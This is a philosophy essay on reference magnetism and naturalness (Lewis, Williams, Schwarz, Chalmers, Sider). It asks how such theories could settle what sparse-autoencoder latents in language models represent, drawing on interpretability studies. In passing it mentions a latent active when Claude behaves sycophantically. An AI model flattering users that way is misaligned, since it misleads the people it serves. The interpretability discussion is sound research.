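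Lewis also suggests measuring eligibility by the length of the chain of definitions that connects something to the properties of physics. These chains are long for cats and puddles, and much longer for miscellaneous classes. Williams turns this into an explicit procedure. He starts with the perfectly natural properties, which are the most natural ones there are, and gives each a predicate in a "canonical" language. The language also has auxiliary vocabulary, such as "and", "not", "all" and "is identical to". A definition of a property is a formula in this language that is necessarily true of exactly the things that have the property. The property's degree of naturalness is the length of its shortest definition, which Williams suggests measuring by the number of connectives, such as "and" and "not".

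A lower number therefore means a more natural property. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, having both has degree 1, because its definition needs one "and". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares being adjacent to something charged with being adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged. If adjacency and charge are perfectly natural and the language has a word for "some", defining the first property takes one connective and defining the second takes four. Nobody has a definition of this kind for "cat" or "green", and it is doubtful that finite ones exist.

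The canonical language also makes grue less natural than green, because it always measures the length of a definition from the perfectly natural properties. Someone who grew up with "grue" and a companion word for the reverse combination could define green in terms of those words and a date. Green would then look like the more complicated property, but the length of its definition in that person's vocabulary doesn't affect how natural it is.

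### Scoring an interpretation

Reference depends on whole interpretations, so the degrees of individual properties have to yield a single number. Williams proposes adding them up over the lexicon, the language's stock of basic words. If I is an interpretation, I(e) is the referent it gives to word e, and D is the degree of naturalness, the theory amounts to choosing the interpretation with the highest score:

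Score(I) = Fit(I) − w × [D(I(e₁)) + D(I(e₂)) + … + D(I(eₖ))]

The first term measures how well the interpretation matches what speakers say and do. The sum in brackets is the total length of the definitions, so a larger sum means lower eligibility. The weight w sets how much fit is worth giving up to shorten the definitions by one unit.

In the scrambled language, the two interpretations fit equally well, so only the sum matters. Williams (2005) observes in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* that the only general way to specify the permuted predicate is to add the permutation to the ordinary definition. If the shortest definition of "green" has n symbols, the permuted predicate therefore needs at least n + 1, and the theory selects the ordinary interpretation for any positive w.

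Adding up degrees of naturalness requires numbers, so a ranking of properties from more to less natural is not enough. Williams shows this with three interpretations, A, B and C, of the words "rock", "tree" and "human". For "rock", A assigns the most natural property, then B, then C. For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none is best. Measuring naturalness by definition length avoids this cycle, but anyone who takes "more natural than" as basic and has no such measure needs another way to combine the rankings.

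The formula leaves three things open, one of which is w, the weight on naturalness. If w were zero, "green" could mean grue, and if it were too large, "grue" would mean green even though the people who use the word carefully explain that it doesn't. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, gives the example of "Europe", which everyone takes to refer to a region with convoluted borders. If w were large, it might refer to a neat rectangle instead, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines inventing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. With enough weight on naturalness, the word would mean only the members of the administration, without anyone knowing it.

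Chalmers argues that we should expect naturalness to agree with the judgements of informed speakers, as when they decide that "gold" excludes fool's gold. He thinks it can at most settle ties that those judgements leave open. This is a good reason to keep w small, or to use naturalness only when two interpretations fit equally well. Either choice gives naturalness a smaller role than Lewis's own wording does, which trades it off against fit.

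The measure of length is open too. One could count connectives, count all symbols, or use Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Williams (2007) expects that nothing essential to his argument depends on this choice. That seems right for scrambled interpretations, whose descriptions are longer than the ordinary one's on any reasonable measure. But the choice could matter when comparing two respectable properties whose definitions have similar lengths.

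The auxiliary vocabulary can even reverse a ranking. Let F, G and H be perfectly natural. Having all three takes two connectives: F and G and H. Having exactly one of F and G takes seven if "and" and "not" are the only connectives:

not (F and G) and not (not F and not G)

If the language also has a connective for "exactly one of", the second property can be defined with one connective and becomes the more natural of the two. Williams notes that the theory would become trivial without some restriction on connectives, since a single connective could replace an arbitrarily long definition. He suggests that some logical operations might be objectively privileged, as some properties are. Someone who accepts Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural properties could still doubt that it extends to logic.

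The sum also can't rank dictionaries as it stands, because a dictionary of 500 latents would tend to have a lower total than one of 5,000 just by having fewer terms. A comparison would need some benefit in the fit term to offset this.

### Newton's "mass" and near-ties

Examples like grue are artificial, but physics has a case in which two serious candidates fit a word about equally well. Newton used "mass" for what he thought was one quantity, but relativity distinguishes two. A body's rest mass is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass also includes its energy of motion and so increases with speed. For a planet moving at 30 kilometres per second, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no way to measure the difference. His theory doesn't favour either candidate, because it treats mass as the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass,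 and momentum as mass times velocity, which is exactly true only of relativistic mass.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" was therefore indeterminate between rest mass and relativistic mass. Williams uses the same case to show how naturalness can break a tie. If rest mass is perfectly natural, its degree is 0, while a definition of relativistic mass has to add something for the energy of motion. The fit terms cancel, so rest mass has the higher score. On Lewis's theory, Newton was then talking about rest mass, although some of what he said about it was false. Williams adds that physicists now usually mean rest mass by "mass", and consider it the more interesting quantity because it doesn't depend on the observer's frame of reference.

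Definition length doesn't fully explain this verdict, attractive as it is. If we took total energy as perfectly natural, relativistic mass would be energy divided by a constant, and rest mass would need the longer definition. We need an independent reason to decide which quantity is perfectly natural, such as the fact that all observers agree on rest mass. Williams also points out that a causal theory of reference could give the same answer, if rest mass enters into causal relations and relativistic mass does not. The case is therefore better evidence that something selects between the two masses than that definition length does.

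Lewis cites Newtonian mass as an example of indeterminacy, in which a term refers equally to both candidates. He does so before introducing eligibility, so he may not have meant the example to show what the completed theory implies. In any case, he accepts that some indeterminacy will remain, since two interpretations can tie for the highest score.

A near-tie can have the same effect, because Lewis thinks the exchange rate w between fit and eligibility is vague. Suppose interpretation I fits better than J by 2 points, but its definitions are longer by a total of 5. I's score minus J's is then 2 − 5w, so I scores higher if w is below 0.4 and J scores higher if it is above. If nothing in the nature of reference fixes w more precisely than between 0.3 and 0.5, neither interpretation is determinately better. Lewis writes that "the sensible realist won't demand perfect determinacy".

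Lewis also mentions a case that bears directly on questions of level. W. V. Quine had asked whether a foreign word that seems to mean "rabbit" might refer instead to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to parts of rabbits that are still attached. Lewis thinks these are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. When the candidates are several sensible ways of dividing the same material, eligibility may differ very little between them, and the choice depends mostly on fit.

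### Belief, sentences and words

The theory described so far is a simplified version. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis says it would be better to start with beliefs and desires and then move on to language, but he will discuss the problem on Putnam's terms. His own account has three stages, and most of it predates his interest in natural properties.

Lewis begins with belief and desire. According to his postscript to *Radical Interpretation*, wanting fame consists in being assigned that desire by the best overall scheme for interpreting creatures of your kind. A scheme has to respect typical causes and effects. For example, if round things in front of the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. The scheme should also assign beliefs and desires that fit people's behavior, so that people tend to do what would satisfy their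 desires if their beliefs were true.

These requirements still allow some strange interpretations. Schwarz gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. We could interpret her as wanting mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and as believing that she has received it. With enough ingenuity, we could make this consistent with everything she perceives and does. Lewis therefore adds that a scheme should, other things equal, attribute reasonable beliefs and desires. Naturalness enters his theory through this requirement. For example, given ordinary evidence, it is more reasonable to believe that emeralds are green than that they are grue.

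The second stage uses convention to get from beliefs to the truth conditions of sentences. English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when they believe that it is raining, and hearers rely on this. Because everyone knows and expects it, the sentence acquires its truth conditions. There are no such conventions for individual words, so words get their semantic values from the grammar that best systematises the truth conditions of sentences. Those values need not be referents in the ordinary sense. Schwarz notes that a good grammar might assign a set of sets to "London" instead of the city.

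Scholars disagree about how much naturalness matters to Lewis's theory. Schwarz thinks Lewis could have dropped it without much loss, since he used it mainly to remove minor indeterminacies in belief and to give truth conditions to sentences too long for anyone to use. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, thinks it is needed but that its influence is indirect. Naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, which affects what people believe, which affects what their sentences mean. Weatherson considers "use plus naturalness" a helpful rule of thumb, but says Lewis never held it as a theory of meaning. Williams also finds a role for naturalness at the last stage, because simplicity is part of what makes a grammar best, and if we measure simplicity in the canonical language, the simplest grammar also has the most eligible referents.

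Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride claim to have decisive evidence that Lewis did hold the simpler theory, but Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* that he is not convinced. Lewis's explicit caveats make it hard to read *Putnam's Paradox* as a statement of his considered view. The simpler theory can still be worth using even if Lewis preferred another, because it is much easier to apply to an SAE latent, which has no conventions or communicative intentions behind it.

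### A duplicate planet and a world of numbers

The difference between the two theories matters most when the simpler one gives the wrong answer. A scrambled interpretation scores lower if we have to specify it by adding a permutation to the ordinary one, but Williams points out that nothing guarantees we will have to. In the published version of his paper, Williams (2007) considers symmetrical universes, a worry John Hawthorne had raised in his comments on the paper.

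Suppose the universe repeats itself, so that a distant planet duplicates Earth. We could then reinterpret each name to refer to the counterpart of its ordinary referent, so that "London" refers to a city on the other planet. Predicates can keep their meanings, because the counterpart of a rainy city is also rainy. Every true sentence without words like "I" or "here" remains true, and no definition gets longer, since any description of London in the canonical language also describes its counterpart. The simple theory therefore seems to imply that there is no fact about which of the two cities "London" names. Williams suggests that we might accept this, since we are confident that our universe is not symmetrical in this way. Still, it would be odd if people could refer to the city they live in only because no distant planet happens to duplicate it.

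Williams also has a reply that stays within the scoring formula. The lexicon includes the word "I", which ordinarily refers to whoever is speaking. If "London" refers to the distant city and "I" still refers to the speaker, "I am in London" is false when someone says it in London. To keep it true, the rule for "I" must become "the counterpart of whoever is speaking", which takes longer to state, so the ordinary interpretation scores slightly better. Williams thinks this also handles Hawthorne's other cases, but not a similar case in mathematics. Swapping the two square roots of −1 leaves the theory of complex numbers unchanged, and there is no speaker to break the symmetry.

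Lewis's fuller account answers this more convincingly because it doesn't depend on a few extra symbols. Rain on Earth causes Londoners to believe it is raining, while rain on the other planet has no effect on them. Their beliefs are therefore about their own surroundings, and so, by convention, are their sentences. Reassigning "London" to the other city would change the truth conditions of "London is rainy", because it could rain in only one of the two cities. Changing the predicates as well could restore the truth conditions, but the result would be the ordinary permutation, with its longer definitions.

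Williams's main objection is that Lewis's theory could even make our words refer determinately to the wrong things. Suppose a community's total theory is consistent with there being exactly n objects. We can then build a model of the theory from the numbers less than n, and specify each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. The whole specification takes some finite number of connectives, m. Now imagine worlds that look just like ours but have more and more layers of structure beneath the quarks. Williams assumes, with Lewis, that perfectly natural properties exist only at the bottom level, so the definitions of "table" and "human" get longer with each added layer, while the list of numbers stays the same length. Once the ordinary interpretation needs more than m connectives, Lewis's theory selects the numerical one instead, and people's names for each other refer to numbers.

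No value of w prevents this, because both interpretations make the total theory true and so have equal fit. Weatherson argues that Lewis's actual theory is immune to the objection, and Schwarz says the theory rules out arithmetical interpretations long before naturalness becomes relevant. Numbers don't cause anyone's perceptions, and people have no convention of saying "it's raining" when some arithmetical fact holds. The same defence works for the scoring formula only if its fit term includes causes and effects as well as true sentences.

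## Why natural properties might be easier to refer to

Lewis's formula gives natural referents a higher score but doesn't explain why they should get one. Philosophers have offered several explanations, with different requirements for reference. Some require speakers with considered opinions about their own words, and an SAE latent has no such opinions. Others require only an interpreter, or a learning process that picks up some properties more easily than others. Whether the theory applies to a network trained by gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the loss) therefore depends on which explanation is right.

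### A contribution from the world

The most direct explanation is that what a word refers to depends partly on which properties are natural, whether or not speakers know or care which ones are. Speakers' use of the word narrows down the candidates, and naturalness determines which of the remaining ones it refers to. Chalmers calls this kind of constraint theory-external because it doesn't work through what speakers believe or are disposed to judge, as a theory-internal constraint does.

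Lewis thought that causation's role in fixing reference was theory-internal. "Gödel" refers to the man responsible for our use of the name only because speakers would judge that it does when someone describes the relevant cases to them. Chalmers argues that the same reasoning applies to naturalness. Naturalness seems to have a strong influence on what "mass" refers to, a weaker one for "weight" (otherwise "weight" would presumably refer to mass), and a still weaker one for "Canberra". This variation follows speakers' attitudes, since they expect mass to be a natural quantity but have no such expectation about Canberra.

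Chalmers then asks whether naturalness can ever overrule the considered judgements of speakers who know all the relevant facts. If it can, we get results as strange as a rectangular Europe, and someone might even stipulate that "glubs" are octagonal tables and be wrong. If it can't, an external constraint is needed only for a few basic words, perhaps only for "natural" itself, because speakers already treat naturalness as part of what it takes to be, for example, gold. Chalmers finds this picture pleasing but odd, and looks for external constraints elsewhere, such as in a word's role in inference or a thinker's direct awareness of their own experiences.

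Chalmers still gives naturalness a limited external role. Saul Kripke invented a function, quus, that agrees with addition for small numbers and gives 5 for larger ones. Suppose a defect in reasoning disposes someone to answer 5 when asked for 65 + 78. Quus fits this disposition better, yet we would ordinarily say that the person means addition and gets the sum wrong. Chalmers suggests that naturalness may settle what a thinker means in cases like this, where the thinker's dispositions are limited or irrational. Norms about what the thinker ought to infer might settle it instead.

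A purely external constraint would apply directly to a network, because it requires only that the network represent things. The evidence for the constraint is harder to apply, because it consists mainly of speakers' judgements about words like "gold", and a latent makes no judgements about what it represents. A language model can produce opinions about the word "gold", but it would take a further argument to show that these are evidence of what a direction in one of its middle layers represents.

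The limited role is more promising. A network that adds short numbers correctly and fails on long ones is rather like Kripke's subject. We need a reason to say that it represents addition and makes mistakes, rather than that it computes some other function perfectly. Training may provide one if the data included long sums, because the loss would have penalised wrong answers to them. If the data didn't include them, naturalness would have to provide the reason alone.

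### The simplest theory of the speaker

Williams connects magnetism to the rest of Lewis's philosophy. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the generalisations that follow from the theory of the world that best balances simplicity and information. But a theory's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. For any complicated physical theory T, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to things just in case T is true. "Something is F" then conveys as much as T in three words. Lewis's remedy was to compare theories in the canonical language, where F needs a definition about as long as T.

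A grammar is also a theory, and for Lewis the best grammar settles what words mean. Williams therefore applies the same remedy to grammars, writing them in the canonical language with one axiom for each word. The axiom for "green" has to contain a definition of green, so its length is the length of that definition plus a constant. The total length of the axioms is the grammar's complexity and, apart from the constants, is also the sum that measures eligibility.

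On this account, an interpretation that assigns natural properties to words is a better theory by a standard that Lewis applied in every field. The properties themselves exert no pull on words. In *Dasgupta's Detonation*, Sider (2022) similarly describes magnetism as a corollary of a widely accepted conception of theoretical virtue. The account also explains how linguists can find out what words mean. They look for the best theory that fits the evidence, and an interpretation is correct because it is the best theory.

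In *Reference Magnetism*, Azzouni (2017) objects that formal simplicity has little to do with how scientists judge one theory simpler than another. He also doubts that the trick with F shows a need for natural properties. Deductive power is a theoretical virtue too, and "Something is F" has none, so we could reject the trick for that reason alone. These objections weaken the case for the canonical language, but some other measure of simplicity may still help to determine reference.

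Williams considers other measures because he doubts that anyone could define shoes or string in terms of microphysics. One option is to count some biological and geological properties as perfectly natural. This would shorten many definitions, though shoes would remain a problem. Another is to measure the length of definitions in a language the interpreter speaks, such as English, which he calls parochial eligibility. But choosing English over French is arbitrary. If French speakers applied "vert" to a slightly bluer range of colours than English speakers call "green", the word should mean that bluer range, but an English standard would favour green. Creatures in an environment that English has no words for could presumably still refer to what they find there. Williams thinks this arbitrariness is a serious fault if reference explains anything in its own right, but perhaps a tolerable one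 if it doesn't.

The simplicity account concerns the best theory of the finished network, so it requires nothing in particular of gradient descent. It does require an interpreter's standard of simplicity and some agreement about the facts the theory must fit, such as which texts activate a latent and how the latent affects the output. Researchers who label latents in English already use a parochial standard, so the problem with "vert" arises for them too. The Arabic-script latent nearly matches an English phrase but is inactive on the definite article, and a shorter label is better only if English is the right language for measuring length. "Base64 text" is a short description for a programmer but would be extremely long in the vocabulary of physics. Unless something favours one of these standards, what a latent represents will depend partly on who is interpreting it.

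### Naturalness without magnets

Schwarz argues that Lewis's account of language does not need a separate preference for natural referents. Several grammars may fit the conventions for whole sentences equally well. We could stipulate that the real grammar is the one with the most natural semantic values. But Schwarz sees no more point in this than in choosing the second most natural, since both grammars give sentences the right truth conditions.

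Some philosophers support magnetism by arguing that people were wrong to call whales "fish", as scientists later discovered, supposedly because the word had always referred to the most natural class containing herrings and carp. Schwarz doubts this account, but thinks that even if it is true, there is a better explanation than magnetism. "Fish" would mean something like "member of the most natural class containing these animals", and competent speakers would know this. Unlike magnetism, this explanation doesn't make a word like "bachelor" refer to a natural class. Typical bachelors might turn out to share some hidden feature, but Schwarz thinks it makes no sense to suppose that a man who lacked it wouldn't be a bachelor. The explanation also lets some words depend on chemical similarity and others on biological similarity. Most importantly, it never gives a word a meaning that none of its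 users know. The role it gives naturalness is very close to what Chalmers means by a theory-internal role.

Schwarz thinks that ordinary charity can rule out most of the bad interpretations of thought that Lewis used naturalness to rule out. Lewis's standard example of a bad interpretation attributes a basic desire for a saucer of mud. But mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup. The attribution is bad because people don't generally have a basic desire for mud, and a similar principle excludes a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo. Schwarz accepts whatever indeterminacy remains. He thinks language obviously has a fairly determinate interpretation, but he regards the belief that it has a perfectly determinate one as a prejudice.

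His reading of Lewis is more contentious. He claims in *Against Magnetism* (2013), the published version of the argument, that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed magnetism. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, reply by quoting Lewis's letters. In 1988 he told Peter Forrest, "My view is inegalitarian-descriptivist", inegalitarianism being the doctrine that some properties are more natural than others. In 2001 he wrote to Mary Kate McGowan that fairly determinate content of thought or language "requires reference magnetism". Janssen-Lauret and MacBride add that Lewis had no earlier account of how individual words get their referents, so *Putnam's Paradox* filled a gap without contradicting his previous work.

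Schwarz responds in *Lewis on magnetism* that Lewis goes on to say in the letter to Forrest that he is joining Putnam in ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language. Schwarz thinks the later letter is compatible with naturalness affecting words only through thoughts. The evidence he finds hardest to explain is a 1993 footnote in which Lewis says that the more eligible referent wins by default if we do nothing to favour a less eligible one. Given the letters and the footnote, "no evidence" looks too strong. But they don't establish that Lewis wanted naturalness to act on words directly, and they have no bearing on whether it does.

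If Schwarz is right about language, a latent's content has to come from something like use, meaning the inputs that activate the latent and its effects on the output. Use can rule out more interpretations for a network than for a person. For example, one strange label for a latent covers base64 text in documents written before 2050 and Hebrew script in later ones. A network with fixed weights processes a given text the same way no matter when it was written, so a latent that is inactive on a Hebrew passage today will be inactive on the same passage written in 2060. The strange label therefore fits the network's dispositions worse than "base64 text" does, and we can reject it without appealing to naturalness.

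Dispositions can't distinguish two properties that coincide on every text the network could receive. For a person, Schwarz would turn to principles about what people normally believe and want. We have no comparable common sense about the middle layers of a language model, so his approach would probably leave more indeterminacy in a network than in a person.

### How often thinkers refer to a property

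Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne make a much more modest proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as relatively noncommittal. They suggest that, other things equal, the more natural a property is, the larger the set of situations allowed by the laws of nature in which someone refers to it. The size of a set is given by the kind of measure used in statistical mechanics. For example, if there are intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, they are far more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other. The proposal assumes that physical facts and laws determine the facts about reference, but it is compatible with many accounts of how.

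Some invented numbers show how this differs from Lewis's theory. Suppose that, out of a million possible populations, 900 have a word for triangles and 10 have a word for the odd figures. We meet a population with a word that must mean one or the other. If our observations are equally likely on both hypotheses, the odds are 90 to 1 that the word means "triangle". If they are 30 times more likely on the hypothesis that the word refers to the odd figures, the odds drop to 3 to 1 but still favour triangles.

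Naturalness and fit trade off here, much as they do in Lewis's formula. But naturalness is now only evidence about what the word means, because something else must have determined what the populations' words meant before we could count the populations. If nothing else determines whether a population means triangles or the odd figures, the measure can't determine it.

This explanation requires only that some properties be easier for gradient descent to learn than others, so that a larger share of training runs produces representations of them. The runs might differ in starting weights, training data or architecture. A researcher has to specify how often each variation occurs, because those frequencies take the place of the physical measure. Whether different learners tend to arrive at the same representations is then an empirical question.

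But ease of learning may have little to do with naturalness. A chemical element that is rarely mentioned is no less natural than one mentioned often, yet Templeton and colleagues found that it was less likely to have its own latent. That result concerns what an SAE learns, but frequency probably affects what the language model learns too. "Other things equal" has to cover frequency, usefulness for predicting the next token and the network's architecture, and these together might explain most of what a network learns.

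Dorr and Hawthorne treat naturalness as a collection of roles, such as making things similar, appearing in laws, supporting induction and being easy to refer to, and ask how many of these a single ranking of properties can fill. A ranking by ease of learning might predict what networks represent but be useless for the other roles. It would then help researchers guess a latent's content, but it would not show that the network's categories match real divisions in the world.

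### Dasgupta's challenge and Sider's reply

Shamik Dasgupta has challenged the idea that natural properties deserve special treatment. In Sider's presentation, "shmatural" properties stand to natural ones as grue stands to green, and "shmeference" favours shmatural properties just as reference favours natural ones. Lewis can say that reference by its nature favours green over grue, but shmeference equally by its nature favours grue over green. The challenge is to explain why anyone should care more about reference than about shmeference.

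Dasgupta accepts that we should think in terms of natural properties, and he explains this by facts about people, as Nelson Goodman did when he traced our preference for "green" to its established place in our language. A realist about naturalness can't accept that explanation, because they want the preference to be objective. But any other explanation seems to have a parallel that favors unnatural properties. If the realist says that natural properties make things similar, Dasgupta can reply that unnatural ones make things "grimilar", and ask why similarity matters more.

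One could reply that this changes the subject, because the question is what scientists ought to look for, not what they "shmought" to look for. Sider, who develops this reply from remarks by Jonathan Schaffer, thinks it is premature. He imagines people who, each time they see a black raven, become more confident that the next one won't be black, and who use "reasonable" so that this counts as reasonable. If all we can say is that our word means something else, our own standard starts to look arbitrary.

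Sider therefore starts with what makes a claim objective. On his view, a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value would change under another meaning that could do the same job and is just as natural. One example is whether a sour-apple drink in a V-shaped glass is a martini. English usage may imply that it is, but we could easily have used "martini" more strictly for much the same purposes, and the stricter meaning would have been no less natural. The answer reflects an arbitrary choice about the word. By contrast, suppose that Mars contains a single lithium atom, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but Sider argues that the sentence is still objectively true because lithium-minus is much less natural than lithium.

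Sider's answer follows from this. Suppose the correct account of "ought" mentions natural properties. Replacing them with gruesome ones produces a rival meaning on which scientists ought to look for gruesome regularities. That meaning is far less natural, so it doesn't threaten the objectivity of our claim that scientists ought to look for natural regularities. Dasgupta could still object that the claim isn't "shmobjective". Sider replies that only the realist's concepts are natural, and that a realist needs no other asymmetry.

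The reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that naturalness matters, because it relies on naturalness at every step. Sider accepts this and aims only to show how a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced by Dasgupta. He succeeds if his assumption about "ought" is correct, though he only sketches an account that would support it. Dasgupta's standard of explanation may also be too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether any claim that something is valuable for its own sake could meet it.

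The challenge is hardest for the view that naturalness contributes externally to reference, since its defenders have to explain why the resulting relation matters. It also affects the simplicity account, because gruesome interpretations would be shorter in a language with basic words for gruesome properties. Schwarz largely avoids the challenge by relying on use.

Dorr and Hawthorne's thesis makes no claim about value, but someone could propose a different measure, on which most populations have words for gruesome properties. For networks, we can answer this practically. If 90 of 100 networks trained from random starting weights learn to represent base64 text, we should expect a similar proportion of the next hundred to do so. A gruesome measure would lead us to expect a different proportion, probably wrongly. But Dasgupta's question also arises for the word "represent", because every network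 that represents base64 text also "shmepresents" some gruesome counterpart, and we can't tell which relation to report by counting training runs. A realist can use Sider's reply, while a researcher with no view about naturalness can prefer whichever relation best helps to predict what the network will do with new text.

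## Applying the theory to one feature

Lewis's formula needs a measure of fit. For a public language, we can base one on how speakers assert sentences, correct each other and act on what they hear. A latent has only an activation value on each token and, through its decoder direction, some influence on what the network computes next. Before we can score interpretations of a latent, we have to decide which of these facts count as its use.

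### Inputs, effects or both

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts theories of mental content by whether they appeal to what is upstream or downstream of a state. Information principles say that a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. For example, certain neurons represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. Use principles say that a state represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. (Lewis's "use" is broader and covers both.) Researchers rely on information when they collect the texts that activate a latent, and on use in Chalmers's sense when they change a latent's value and watch the output. Both kinds of evidence support the reading that the Golden Gate latent represents the bridge, because it activates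 on text about the bridge and amplifying it makes Claude talk about the bridge obsessively.

According to Chalmers, many philosophers think neither kind of principle is enough. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open. Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two in a study of a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predicted from the network's internal activity whether a square held a black or a white tile. This showed that the information was present, though not that the network relied on it. They then altered the activity so that a probe would classify a square as white instead of black, and the network made moves that suited a white tile.

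The philosopher Jacqueline Harding includes both conditions in her definition of representation in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises her view, a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information to perform its task. She also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* leaves this condition out, on the grounds that it is doubtful whether representation and misrepresentation explain anything by themselves.

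Misrepresentation still matters for labelling latents. Suppose a base64 latent also activates on a few stray tokens elsewhere. We could say that it represents base64 text and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "base64 text or one of those stray tokens" and is never wrong. The second label correlates better with the latent's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out a related problem with Fred Dretske's notion of information. On that notion, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If a state represented only the information it carried, it could never misrepresent. A theory of content therefore needs a reason to prefer a label with a few errors to one with none. Lewis's formula provides one, since the label without errors has a longer definition.

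### When inputs and effects disagree

Bricken and colleagues note that every latent in their one-layer model has an "action" reading as well as an "input" reading. For example, a base64 latent responds to base64 strings and makes further base64 more likely. The two readings usually agree, but sometimes the action reading fits the activations more neatly. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose also activates on "special" and "this", which make more sense as words that a noun phrase can follow. A latent for DNA sequences activates on the end of the prefix "5'-", which often introduces a sequence. The prefix is not DNA, so this activation is an error under a label based on inputs. But removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so the label "DNA comes next" fits.

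The digit latent is harder to interpret because its two readings involve incompatible properties. It activates when the current token is a digit in base64, and it makes base64 tokens that are not digits more likely to come next. We could treat it as a report about the current token or as an instruction about the next one. The first seems better. Given how the tokenizer merges digits, "digit in base64" explains why the latent makes another digit less likely. "A non-digit comes next" doesn't explain why the latent is mostly inactive on letters, since non-digits often follow letters too.

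In larger models, the texts that activate a latent are an unreliable guide to its effects. Liu and Deng argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) that activating texts provide only half of an account of a latent. They examine its encoder weights and decoder direction without using any text.

To find out which tokens a latent recognises, they compare its encoder weights with the model's input vector for each token. To find out which tokens it predicts, they pass its decoder direction through the matrix that gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They also compare the decoder direction with the weights of the next layer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. One comparison checks whether the direction affects which other positions a position attends to, and another checks whether it affects how much later positions attend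 to that position.

Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in how the model represents them, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed this test for the tokens they predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents that respond to a coherent group of tokens were common in the early layers and almost absent later. Latents that predict such a group became steadily more common with depth. Setting a semantic latent to zero changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparable latents that failed the test, the median was between 0.02 and 0.13.

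The test is better at showing that a latent has an effect than at identifying its content. Liu and Deng set the cut-offs by inspecting latents at different values, so the figure of a quarter depends partly on their choice. The spelling condition would probably also exclude some latents with clear content. The base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied predict tokens such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp", whose spellings have little in common.

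Some latents may have a use without representing any property of the text. Liu and Deng found latents that strongly affect where the next layer attends. Removing one that shapes a position's query changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much, on the median comparison, as removing a matched latent. Such a latent may be more like a grammatical word than like "green". Chalmers raises a similar doubt about a latent that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. People can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the latent might reflect a trait of the model's behaviour rather than something the model represents. The formula would assign a referent to any latent we applied it to, even one that represents nothing.

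A latent's effects can also vary from one text to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent to avoid counting reconstruction error as an effect. Very few latents pushed the logits in the same direction in every context.

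The researchers distinguish latents tied to stable information, such as which country a city is in, from latents that help the model perform an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the model receives a string of random words, finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies the word that followed it. Latents associated with operations like this mostly had scattered effects, while those associated with countries had more orderly effects, though usually spread over several directions. They selected the two groups by different methods, which might explain part of the difference.

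A latent's effects can be scattered across tokens and still be regular under another description. For example, a latent that helps with copying will favour "enlarged" in one prompt and "berry" in another if those are the correct words. Both words fit the description "the word that followed this pattern earlier". So how well an interpretation fits a latent's effects depends on how we describe those effects, as well as on what we measure.

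A latent's inputs and effects can even support interpretations at different levels of generality. The inputs of the Gemma latent discussed earlier, which activates on the word "short", suggest a specific word, but removing the latent also deprives the model of the information that the word begins with S. A measure of fit must use both the activating texts and the removal experiment to capture both the latent's specificity and this more general property.

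### What training history adds

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) draw on externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its surroundings and history. In Putnam's standard example, a planet has a different liquid, XYZ, in place of water, and someone there who was just like you internally would use "water" to refer to XYZ. Cappelen and Dever try to remove the specifically human elements from such theories so that they can apply to AI systems. Their main example is SmartCredit, a system that classifies loan applicants as "high risk". Its output can be about financial risk because of how the system came to produce it, even if nothing inside the system resembles a human thought about risk.

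According to a review in *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Making AI Intelligible* starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. The obvious candidate for the meaning of the output "high risk" is therefore what people mean when they say it. A latent has no corresponding utterance, because it starts as a numbered unit that a researcher then has to label.

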